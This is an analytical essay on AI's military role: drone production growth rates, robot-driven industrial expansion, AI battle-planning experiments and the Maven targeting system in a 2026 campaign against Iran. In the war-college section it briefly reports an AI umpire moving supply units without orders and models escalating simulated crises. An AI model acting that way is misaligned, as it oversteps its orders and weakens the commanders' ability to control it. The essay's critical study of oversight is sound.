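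The Army set its own, larger goal in November 2025, when it said it would field at least a million drones within two to three years, partly through SkyFoundry, a programme to make drones in its own depots, according to Fletcher (2025). A month earlier, General James Mingus had promised 10,000 drones a month within a year, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. But by April 2026 the programme had become "100 percent a commercial partnership", said Rich Martin, the supply chain director at Army Materiel Command. Martin said in Aviation Today's *Army’s SkyFoundry Plan To Build Own Cheap Drones Has ‘Evolved’* (2026) that neither the Army nor the country could yet make drones on that scale.

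In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East. Over 24,000 of these were counter-drone systems and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is asking for roughly $50 billion more for autonomous and robotic systems and expects to buy millions of attack drones in later years. That much money would probably attract new suppliers, but their factories will take time to build.

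### Robots that build robots

Some researchers think AI would eventually remove these shortages, because robots could make the motors, the machines that make the motors, and more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar called this *The Industrial Explosion* in a 2025 essay. Binder, a physicist by training who studies catastrophic risks at the funder Coefficient Giving, has since tried to calculate how fast it would happen.

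His argument starts with artificial general intelligence, which he thinks is still some way off. An AI that can do every job a person can do remotely should also be able to control a robot. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

Today, a country that builds twice as many factories can't run them without twice as many workers, or much more productive ones. In Binder's model, robots remove that limit, so the economy can use most of its output to expand production. He starts with US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the aluminium that aircraft makers buy from smelters. He then substitutes robots and chips for workers and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year,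 or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays.

This estimate assumes no new inventions, so a superintelligence might go faster. But it also assumes that the economy is already automated and reinvests all its output. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months. Growth is slower still in Binder's model of the transition, where electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time.

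The arithmetic of any such expansion is:

output = starting output × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *t* is the time elapsed and *d* is the doubling time. If a country starts at 10,000 drones a month and doubles production every 12 months, it makes 80,000 a month after three years. That is useful, but Ukraine already makes several times as many. If production doubles every three months instead, the country makes about 41 million a month after three years. The table shows results for other doubling times from the same starting point.

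| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Drones a month after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | The world's industrial economy | 11,500 |
| 33 months | World drone production, 2022–2025 | 21,000 |
| 14 months | Ukraine's drone production, 2024–2025 | 59,000 |
| 12 months | Roughly Binder's fully automated economy | 80,000 |
| 10 months | Fast end of Denain and Rivière's range for drones after a surge in demand | 121,000 |
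| 3 months | Illustration only | 41 million |

The economist Robin Hanson gives the first figure in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, as the baseline that factory-made labour would overturn. The second is also from Denain and Rivière.

Ukraine's growth in production makes the Army's goal of a million drones look less far-fetched. A steady 10,000 a month would produce only 360,000 in three years, but if output doubled every 14 months, the total would reach about a million. The Army would first have to reach 10,000 a month, though, and then increase output as fast as Ukraine did.

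Growth in Ukraine's output is slowing. The doubling time rose from about eight months between 2023 and 2024 to about 14 months between 2024 and 2025. If the independent analysts are right about 2026, it is now between 20 months and three years. Small industries often grow quickly at first, then slow as they use up spare workers, buildings and parts.

Some arms production grew faster in the Second World War. According to Denain and Rivière, American tank production at its wartime pace grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year, doubling in under six months. Fighter production doubled in about eight months. Doubling every three months would be nearly twice as fast as the growth in tank production, and that pace would have to continue for three years.

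The surges in drone and tank output also both drew on a much larger outside industry. Ukraine could buy Chinese motors, and the American government could take over car factories. A whole economy that is copying itself has no larger economy to draw on, so the surges are a poor guide to how fast such an economy could grow, though a better one to what a state might do with its weapons industry in a war.

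The time it takes to build new factories also limits how fast output can grow. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with an unlimited budget, a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant takes only six to ten months. If a new factory takes eight months, a country that wanted to double output every three months by building factories would always need more than five times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Doubling every 12 months would require only about 0.6 times as much.

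AI could shorten construction, and robots could do some of it. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out superintelligent management and robots building robots, so their estimates may be too slow for the world Binder imagines. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill go much further and discuss a case for weekly doubling. They expect three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human workers, and finally machines build things atom by atom.

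Weekly doubling could not last long. Ten weeks of it would take the port from 10,000 drones a month to about 10 million, and a year would take it to 45 billion billion. The economy would run out of some necessary input well before then. In an explosion like this, production would grow rapidly for a short time until it reached a physical limit, and the level of that limit would matter more than *d*.

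Over the next few years, doubling production of simple drones about once a year looks achievable if a government is willing to pay and can get the parts. Doubling it every three months looks very unlikely until robots can both build factories and work in them, which no country has come close to demonstrating.

The doubling time also determines how much a lead in AI is worth. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. But if the rival starts with ten times as many factories, the leader needs more than three years of doubling to catch up, even if the rival builds no more. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states might win the industrial race even if they lose the race to AGI. China's much shorter construction times make that plausible.

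### What could run out

The formula can't show what would stop the growth, such as a parts shortage. A factory needs every component to finish a drone, so a shortage of a single cheap one can delay production.

**Explosives and propellants.** Russia's plan includes 7.8 million warheads, presumably because attack drones need them. Western countries have found it hard to increase production of explosive weapons quickly. Denain and Rivière find that American and European production of artillery shells was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, doubling every 16 months. Robots might help more here than in most industries, because fully automating an explosives plant would remove the risk of workers dying in an accident, but production would still require the plant and its chemicals.

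Small electric motors use powerful magnets, usually made with rare earth metals, and China dominates their production. Binder argues that the world has enough minerals for a far larger economy, and that mining is only about 1% of economic output, so even large cost increases would hardly slow growth. He is probably right about the long run, but a country that loses its magnet supply in the first month of a war can't wait for a new mine and refinery. It could stockpile magnets beforehand or design motors that need fewer of them, and AI might be very good at designing such motors.

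Binder accepts that the machines needed to build robots are in short supply. Denain and Rivière find that robot production is limited most by precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers could make enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, so the shortage would delay robot production more than permanently limit it. Simple drones don't need these gears.

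**Chips and power.** Denain and Rivière expect drone makers to run short of propellers and possibly chips eventually, but still think the world could make 100–200 million drones a year by the end of 2030. The AI that runs the factories would need far more advanced chips than the drones, and only a few plants can make those. Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect long-run growth, but that doesn't help a country that can't buy them at all. Power is a serious problem for an entire robot economy but less so for drone assembly, because a government at war can take electricity from other users.

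**Skilled repair.** Binder has a good answer to the objection that robots won't be able to do everything. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could switch to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But a former accountant wouldn't immediately be able to repair a machine tool. AI could guide beginners through a headset, as in the first of Davidson and MacAskill's phases, and this may well be how AI first raises arms production.

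These growth estimates don't account for an enemy bombing the factories. If output doubles every 12 months, it grows by about 6% a month, so an enemy could stop the growth by destroying roughly 6% of capacity each month. If output doubles every three months, the enemy would have to destroy about a fifth of capacity each month. Faster growth therefore makes bombing less effective, but a country gets this protection only once its output is already growing that fast.

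Ukraine has kept expanding drone production under Russian missile attack partly because its drone makers are small and numerous. Making Denain and Rivière's ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas, which would be hard to hide. AI could make scattered production more efficient by managing hundreds of workshops as if they were one factory, sending motors to those that had not just been bombed. It can do much less for power stations, chip plants and explosives works, which are hard to split into smaller sites and which a sensible enemy would attack first.

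## Can AI plan battles better than a human staff?

AI has achieved some of its best military results in planning. In a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, 97% of the best AI tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of those made by military personnel. But the tools handled only one step of planning, and a workable plan may still lose to a clever enemy.

### How a staff makes a plan

Suppose higher headquarters orders the general in the port example to keep fuel coming ashore for ten days. The staff start with mission analysis to work out what the order requires. It doesn't include protecting the ferry lane, but they add that task because tankers can't reach the pier if a sunken ferry blocks the channel. The staff also list what the force may not do, separate facts from assumptions, note what the general still needs to find out, and restate the mission in one sentence.

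They then draft courses of action, such as massing both air-defence batteries around the fuel pier or splitting them to cover the ammunition stores. They test these in a war game, in which some officers play the enemy and the two sides take turns. If the staff mass the batteries at the pier, the enemy team may attack the ammunition stores with explosive boats, and the staff must respond. The game takes so long that a staff in a hurry may play only a turn or two.

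Next, the staff compare the plans on the measures the general cares about, such as fuel landed and interceptors used, and the general chooses one. Finally, the staff write the order, which usually covers the situation, the mission, how the force will carry it out, supplies, the chain of command, and communications.

Early mistakes affect every later step. If the staff forget the ferry lane during mission analysis, all three plans they draft will probably ignore it, including the one they choose.

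### How an AI planner does the same work

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how software could take over these steps up to the choice of a plan. Park is a lieutenant colonel in South Korea's defence ministry, and Kim works for the country's defence research agency. The paper presents a design but no test results, though it shows clearly what an AI planner would need.

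The system takes in maps, weather data, images, voice reports, sightings of the enemy and the order from higher headquarters. A language model extracts the order's stated tasks, implied tasks and limits.

Other software maps enemy forces. It starts with a template of how the enemy arranges its forces under its doctrine, for example with command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills. It fits the template to the real terrain and corrects it with sightings. A generative model then estimates where the unseen units are, and the software marks them on the map with dashed lines. It uses this map to rank the enemy's possible actions by likelihood and danger.

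The system then generates candidate plans and plays each one against the enemy's most likely plan in an AI war game. It scores the plans on criteria such as probability of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends the best one with an explanation. Park and colleagues want a human commander to make the final decision.

They also think that, with good enough data, current AI can generate all the possible courses of action. This can't be literally true for a sizable force. If a commander has 16 units and four bridges, there are 4<sup>16</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, ways just to assign the units to bridges. Any planner, human or machine, has to ignore almost all of the possibilities, so planning well requires choosing the right ones to consider.

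The design is weakest in how it treats the enemy. The plan that does best against the most likely enemy action may do badly against the second most likely. An enemy who can guess the template could put a fake command post on the hill. The software could test each plan against many enemy plans, but somebody would still have to think of the enemy plans that aren't in the doctrine.

COA-GPT, an earlier American system (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), planned an attack in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a related model that could read images. The attackers had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy the defenders and seize an objective.

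The model received the mission, the bridges' coordinates, the position and type of every unit on both sides, and a few lines of military doctrine. It returned a named plan, a short explanation and one command for each of the 16 attacking units. A unit could either move to a point and fight whatever it met, or attack a particular enemy unit. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary English.

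The game scored the plans by adding ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracted ten for each friendly unit lost and each retreat back across a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds, while an earlier AI method needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version's average score was only 3.4% below a human expert's. However, the plans scored best after human advice, and the second round of advice supplied a large part of the plan by specifying how to divide the force and which enemy units to attack.

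COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods. It gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the expert could direct units throughout the battle. The scoring may have understated how much these losses would matter to a real commander, because a unit that crossed a bridge and was then destroyed scored zero overall, the same as one that stayed safely behind.

The defenders followed a script, holding fixed positions and shooting at whatever came within range. *IFPV* (2026) describes a newer system in which a group of AI agents writes plans and a simulated adversary tests them. Compared with a single language model planning in one step, the system raised mission success by 19.4% and cut the average cost of operations by 41.7%. This suggests that a simulated adversary helps AI planners improve, but it doesn't show that they plan better than a human staff.

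### Mission analysis is still difficult for AI

Park and colleagues think mission analysis demands the most precision of any planning step. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis in ten invented crises. Each model read ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory, and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another AI model marked the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by planning experts.

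The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner had to infer. The models did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know, at 31%. Each model's briefs also averaged three to five mistakes that the experts had warned against, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

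One scenario involved an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and called for releasing evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. It also referred to "willing regional partners," although the documents named seven governments. The brief would have read well to a busy general, but an officer arranging bases and overflights would have needed the names.

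About 60% of the failures on required points were outright omissions like these. Raising the reasoning effort of five models from low to high didn't reliably help. Scores sometimes fell, and none changed by more than 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1.

A human staff wouldn't score 100% either. The researchers had no human briefs for comparison, and they note that a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Four experts who marked a sample of the AI briefs agreed only moderately, so some of the "missing" points are matters of opinion. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which also sells planning software to the military. The results are good evidence that current models miss a lot, but they can't show whether a human staff would miss more.

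### The Air Force's experiments

The Air Force has compared people and AI more directly in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, software teams had one or two weeks to build a tool for one type of decision. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, worked on simulated problems without the tools, and the Air Force compared the results.

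| | DASH-1, April 2025 | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable against something detected | Match a weapon to a target | Turn a chosen action into a full course of action with supporting forces |
| Software teams | Four companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team |
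| People alone | Baseline only | Three options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable |
| With AI | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions | Ten options in about eight seconds | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool |

The DASH-1 figures come from Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Henley works in Air Force public affairs and wrote the official accounts of all three experiments. American and Canadian battle managers first worked on a set of problems without AI, then on similar problems with it. The AI tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone, with about the same error rate. The comparison probably favours the tools slightly, because the crews had already practised before using them.

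The published accounts of DASH-2 seem to disagree. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the AI's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". His figures of ten plans in eight seconds for the AI and three in 16 minutes for humans led to the Breaking Defense headline *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

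DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* confirms that the task was to match weapons to targets. A typical output would therefore be closer to "use this aircraft and this missile against that radar" than to a plan for defending the port, so calling these outputs "battle plans" overstates them.

The two accounts of accuracy can both be right if the people also proposed many options that wouldn't work. Henley gives no accuracy figure for the people, but she says one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of a tool's recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, about three in ten options wouldn't work, which is consistent with Claude's warning. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a tool choosing an infrared-guided weapon when the weather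 is too cloudy for it. In that case the tool left out a relevant fact rather than inventing one.

The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Ten options in eight seconds is about 4,500 an hour, close to the rate of two companies that each produced more than 6,000 in an hour for roughly 20 problems. By Claude's figures, a human team would produce about 11 an hour. Yet Henley also writes that the machines produced 30 times more options than the human teams, which would be only a few hundred an hour. The lower figure may be an average that includes slower tools. The popular claim that AI was 400 times faster refers to listing options, not reaching a decision.

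DASH-3 produced the most impressive result. American, Canadian and British personnel planned an airstrike, rerouted aircraft from a damaged base, investigated a strange electronic signal and protected a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the figures of 97% and 48%, and quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team, as saying that the AI was up to 90% faster. That would cut 19 minutes to just under two, which doesn't quite match his claim that the AI took less than a minute, but either would be a large saving.

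Ohlund acknowledged limits to the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company with the 97% score had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so its software could use them.

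Some of these caveats support the AI, because war is also stressful and unfamiliar, and officers will forget things then too. But the information in a war will be messier than 20 pages that a software company has had time to tidy, and experienced planners would presumably have done better than 48%.

Air Force staff also added the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so DASH-3 was a poor test of whether the tools had overcome the problem Claude described. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations and that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

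In May 2026, the Air Force joined three of the steps together in a follow-up experiment. A captain quoted in Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, but with the tools finished five or six in the same time. This is one officer's estimate, and the team had a week's practice in between, but it is probably a better guide to the time saved than the 400-fold figure. The Air Force held another DASH in July, with a crew led by a member of the Space Force, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

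### What the experiments did not measure

The Air Force published the viability score of the best tool in DASH-3, not the average across the seven teams. The best of seven will usually score higher than the typical one, partly through luck. A fair comparison would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average human team. An air force that bought only the best tool would care more about that tool's score, but it would need to retest it on new problems.

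"Viable" is also a low standard. A viable plan for the port might use the right missiles, have enough fuel and break no rules, but still lose the ammunition stores. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains who graded the plans in DASH-3, or whether the graders knew which ones came from a machine.

DASH also didn't test the plans against an enemy who could adapt. If the AI always defends the fuel pier first, a competent enemy will notice after a few raids and attack something else. It didn't test long campaigns either. The problems lasted about an hour, while a general has to decide on day two how many interceptors to save for day nine. American forces have used AI in a real campaign against Iran, but Park and colleagues say they used it to analyse intelligence and prioritise targets.

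Military colleges have come a little closer to testing whole plans. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which 32 officers planned a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. An AI agent umpired the exercise by working out the results of each side's moves. The officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two.

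The nine turns may be the total for two groups, in which case each group was perhaps two to five times faster. In the sixth turn, the AI found a fuel shortage at a forward base that the supply planners had missed. According to the article, the officers with AI also identified 40% more risks and alternative plans. Two of the college's staff and four officers studying there wrote the article, and their enthusiasm is unsurprising because they want the Army to make such games standard.

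Officers had to supervise the AI. They raised the enemy's effectiveness when the AI underestimated how many missiles would arrive together, and stopped it from moving supply units without orders. Earlier versions had favoured the American side, so an American staff that relied on them as an umpire would have overrated its own plans.

Two exercises at the Army War College went worse. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that in July 2025 asked Donovan, Scale AI's military assistant, for a plan. The plan ignored limits on resources, but the team built on it for half an hour before noticing. Even then, one member defended it because "the machine said it was okay."

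In the other exercise, students wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, so the omission shows that the AI failed to catch the students' oversight, but not that it did worse than they did. Donovan's first proposal was far more aggressive than the students' final one, which fits wider concerns about language models escalating simulated crises. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's.

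War Room, the War College's online journal, reports that teachers at the college have had a better experience with AI that helps umpires write replies to students' moves. This may make war games cheaper without improving the plans. Air Force leaders expect to go further. According to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), one said on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform war games.

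Chinese research is much harder to assess. Defense Tech Insights (2025), a defence blog, describes work on a "virtual commander" that would let researchers run hundreds or thousands of simulations of a battle and use the results to improve both their software and their doctrine. It infers that the Chinese military wants AI war-gaming to be central to planning. That is plausible, since American forces want the same thing, but running many simulations doesn't show that the resulting plans are good. A Chinese simulator would have to rely on guesses about how American commanders behave, just as an American one relies on guesses about China.

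The Small Wars Journal article, written by officers, goes further and asserts that China already uses AI at scale to plan campaigns. It offers no evidence for this claim, which helps its argument that the US Army must hurry.

### Choosing becomes the slow step

Suppose radar at the port detects a raid half an hour away. The staff write three plans in 16 minutes, and the general spends two minutes judging each one, so the decision takes 22 minutes. An AI writes ten plans in eight seconds. If the general also spends two minutes on each of those, the decision takes just over 20 minutes, so the AI saves less than two minutes.

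| Method | Writing | Judging at two minutes a plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write three plans | 16 minutes | 6 minutes | 22 minutes |
| AI writes ten, general reads all | 8 seconds | 20 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| AI writes ten, general reads three | 8 seconds | 6 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| AI writes 300, general reads all | About 3 minutes | 10 hours | About 10 hours |

The last row uses the speed of the two companies that produced the most options in DASH-2, about 300 per problem. The general would not finish reading the options until long after the raid had ended.

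The extra reading has some benefit, because the best of ten plans may be better than the best of three. But two minutes may be too short to judge any of them properly. A general who knows the weapons could spot an unsuitable missile in that time, but noticing that a well-written plan never mentions the ferry lane takes longer. Omissions are the main weakness that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found.

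AI could score the plans and show the general only the best three. Suppose seven of ten plans are good, and a checking program rejects 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. On average, 6.3 good plans and 0.3 bad ones remain, so the share of good plans rises from 70% to about 95%. The check might take seconds.

Checking an AI's battle plans works well when the checker has information that the planner lacks. If the planner doesn't account for clouds, a checker with the weather forecast will reject a plan that relies on an infrared missile before the general sees it. But if both use the same faulty model of the weapon, the bad plan will pass every time, possibly with a high score. Developers can reduce this problem by using different models and data for the planner and the checker, and by testing the checker against real exercises.

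Comparing many plans creates another problem. The simulator's scores contain errors, so the plan with the highest score is likely to be one that the simulator has overrated, and a general should expect it to do worse than predicted. If the errors are typically as large as the real differences between plans, about half of the top plan's apparent advantage comes from error.<sup></sup> Generating more plans still helps, but by less than the rise in the top score.

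Somebody also has to decide how much each site counts toward a plan's score. Suppose massing the batteries gives the fuel pier a 90% chance of surviving and the ammunition stores 50%, while splitting them gives 70% and 80%. If fuel and ammunition matter equally, splitting scores higher, 75 to 70. If fuel matters twice as much, massing scores higher, about 77 to 73. The software can do this arithmetic instantly, but the right weights depend on why the port matters, which the general may know only from a conversation with the army commander.

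AI scoring can therefore remove much of the delay, especially when the questions are about range, fuel and timing. The general's most important work then comes before the raid, when there is time to set priorities, question the simulator's assumptions and review some of the rejected plans. During the raid, the general would mostly approve whichever plan scored highest.

Ohlund wants computers to prepare a high-quality "menu of decisions" for the right commander. A good staff already does this, and a general can't read everything the staff read. But a general can ask an officer why an option is missing and judge from the answer whether the officer had considered it. An AI can answer too, though a fluent answer from a language model is weaker evidence that it had considered the option before being asked.

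At the staff college, officers discussed each of the AI's results for 60 to 90 seconds. Each result was typically 800 to 1,200 words long, which would take one person several minutes to read. Several officers could divide up the text, but under more pressure they might skim it. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people think about a problem before they consult AI. In the port, the staff could spend three minutes sketching their own plan before opening the AI's list. This would use up some of the time saved but make it easier to notice what the list lacks.

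A far more capable AI might need to show the general only one plan, with the reasons for it and the ways it could fail. The general might not be able to tell whether the plan was brilliant or subtly wrong. If the AI had repeatedly outperformed good human staffs in exercises where opponents tried to fool it, the general could reasonably follow its advice without fully understanding it. The experiments so far are too narrow to provide such a record.

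## How much of a war does AI already direct?

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, tested military AI far harder than any exercise had. AI helped US forces find, rank and strike thousands of targets, but no public evidence suggests that it set the campaign's goals or decided when it should end.

### How a target moves through Maven

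US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, chose its targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. The current system combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. By 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

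In an example from Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an investigation by The Economist, an Iranian mentions on Telegram that a missile launcher has just driven past. Maven matches the message with satellite data showing emissions from military radios. It can then propose the launcher as a target and recommend a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on a target, compares the forces that could hit it by distance, fuel and time, and orders the strike without leaving the program.

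Most of CENTCOM's work is less immediate. Its intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Other staff turn the database into a war plan, and then into orders for aircraft, typically two days ahead. The table shows who did what, as far as outsiders can tell. It draws mainly on CSIS, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

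| Step | What software did | What people did | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Put radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted messages and other data on one map | Checked the labels that AI gave to objects | How much of the data was out of date |
| Proposing targets | Detected objects and compared them with military databases | Kept the target database and the no-strike lists | How many targets began as a machine's suggestion |
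| Ranking | Sorted targets by type and importance | Asked for options for particular scenarios | How the software measured importance |
| Matching weapons | Suggested units, munitions and lines of attack | A specialist called a weaponeer matched munitions to targets | How often people overruled the software |
| Legal review | Reportedly helped to judge whether strikes were legal | A lawyer advised the commander | How far lawyers relied on the software |
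| Approval | Displayed the options | Selected every target, as Pentagon policy requires | How long people took, and how many targets they rejected |
| Strike | Carried orders and tracked the results | Wrote the war plan and launched the weapons | How much of the order-writing AI did |
| Assessment | Reviewed damage reports and produced new target lists within minutes | Remained responsible for checking AI's labels | How accurate the assessments were |

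AI's role in legal review is particularly unclear. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI even to evaluate whether its targeting is legal. The reports don't distinguish between software that warns a lawyer about a nearby hospital, which would be useful, and software that drafts the lawyer's conclusion, which would be more worrying.

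Who is in command depends most on approval, which is also unclear. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders don't know how closely people oversaw the AI in Iran. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting may now move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That worry had grown since the first day of the war, when an American strike hit a school in Minab.

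Accounts also differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that CENTCOM used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helped officers work with Maven's other parts but did not recommend targets itself. Much of the software that combines data and assesses damage is older than any large language model. According to The Decoder's summary, The Washington Post reported that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, which fits either account.

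The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has since written in a sworn statement that AI helped US forces deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that he was crediting a second model, Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Stanley was arguing in a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres that Grok must keep running, so he had a reason to stress its importance. CENTCOM may well have used both models, for different tasks.

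### What 1,000 targets in a day shows

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, which Klare reports, they struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley's figure in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* is for targets, each of which can take more than one strike, though some reports give 13,000 as the number of strikes. RUSI's researchers say the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history.

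AI explains only part of the scale of the Iran operation. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, called the operation nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq. If he is right, American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven. The tenfold figure makes more sense as a claim about how fast a staff can process targets, because the number they can hit also depends on aircraft, missiles and preparation time.

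Maven's clearest effect is to reduce the number of people needed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. Tech Brew misapplied the exercise figure to the Iran war, for which CENTCOM has not published a number. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led the corps' work on Maven, said that staff could do the larger job of planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people.

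Officers could have spent longer than 86 seconds checking each target, because many people were working at once and CENTCOM had probably prepared most of the first day's targets before the war. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. A team of 20, each working 12 hours, would have about 14 minutes per target for all the steps together. The rate alone therefore can't show whether the checking was careful. Later in the campaign there were fewer targets a day, but more of them were presumably new, so they may have received less scrutiny than the early ones.

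The Pentagon has published more about how much its staff used AI than about how well it worked. Daily use of Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A heavy individual user goes through up to 250,000 tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense, so the peak matched the use of about 80,000 such people. Automated agents reading long intelligence reports may account for much of that total. When Al-Monitor (2026) asked about Maven's performance in the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment.

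### Why a target list isn't a campaign

Suppose the general defending the port now has 300 long-range missiles, and AI finds 100 good targets a day. Firing at all of them would use up the missiles in three days. If the port has to stay open for ten days, the general can hit only 30 targets a day and must leave the other 70 alone.

Which 30 targets to hit depends on the purpose. The general should attack launchers to stop tomorrow's raid, but the drone factory is a better target for weakening next month's raids. If the government hopes to negotiate, it may want to spare the enemy's headquarters so that someone is left to talk to. Faster software would find 1,000 targets instead of 100, but the general would still have 300 missiles and would still have to choose which 30 targets to hit.

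The Iran campaign seems to have run into a similar limit. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim from *Project Maven*, Katrina Manson's book on the programme, that targeting can now reach 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, US forces would have needed less than three days for the 13,000 targets that took them 38 days. After three weeks they were hitting 300 to 500 a day, so finding targets was probably no longer what held them back.

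Stanley later said the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Maven already factors in stock levels when recommending a weapon for a target. That helps with individual strikes, but a staff that chooses a sensible weapon 13,000 times can still run short of missiles for the next war.

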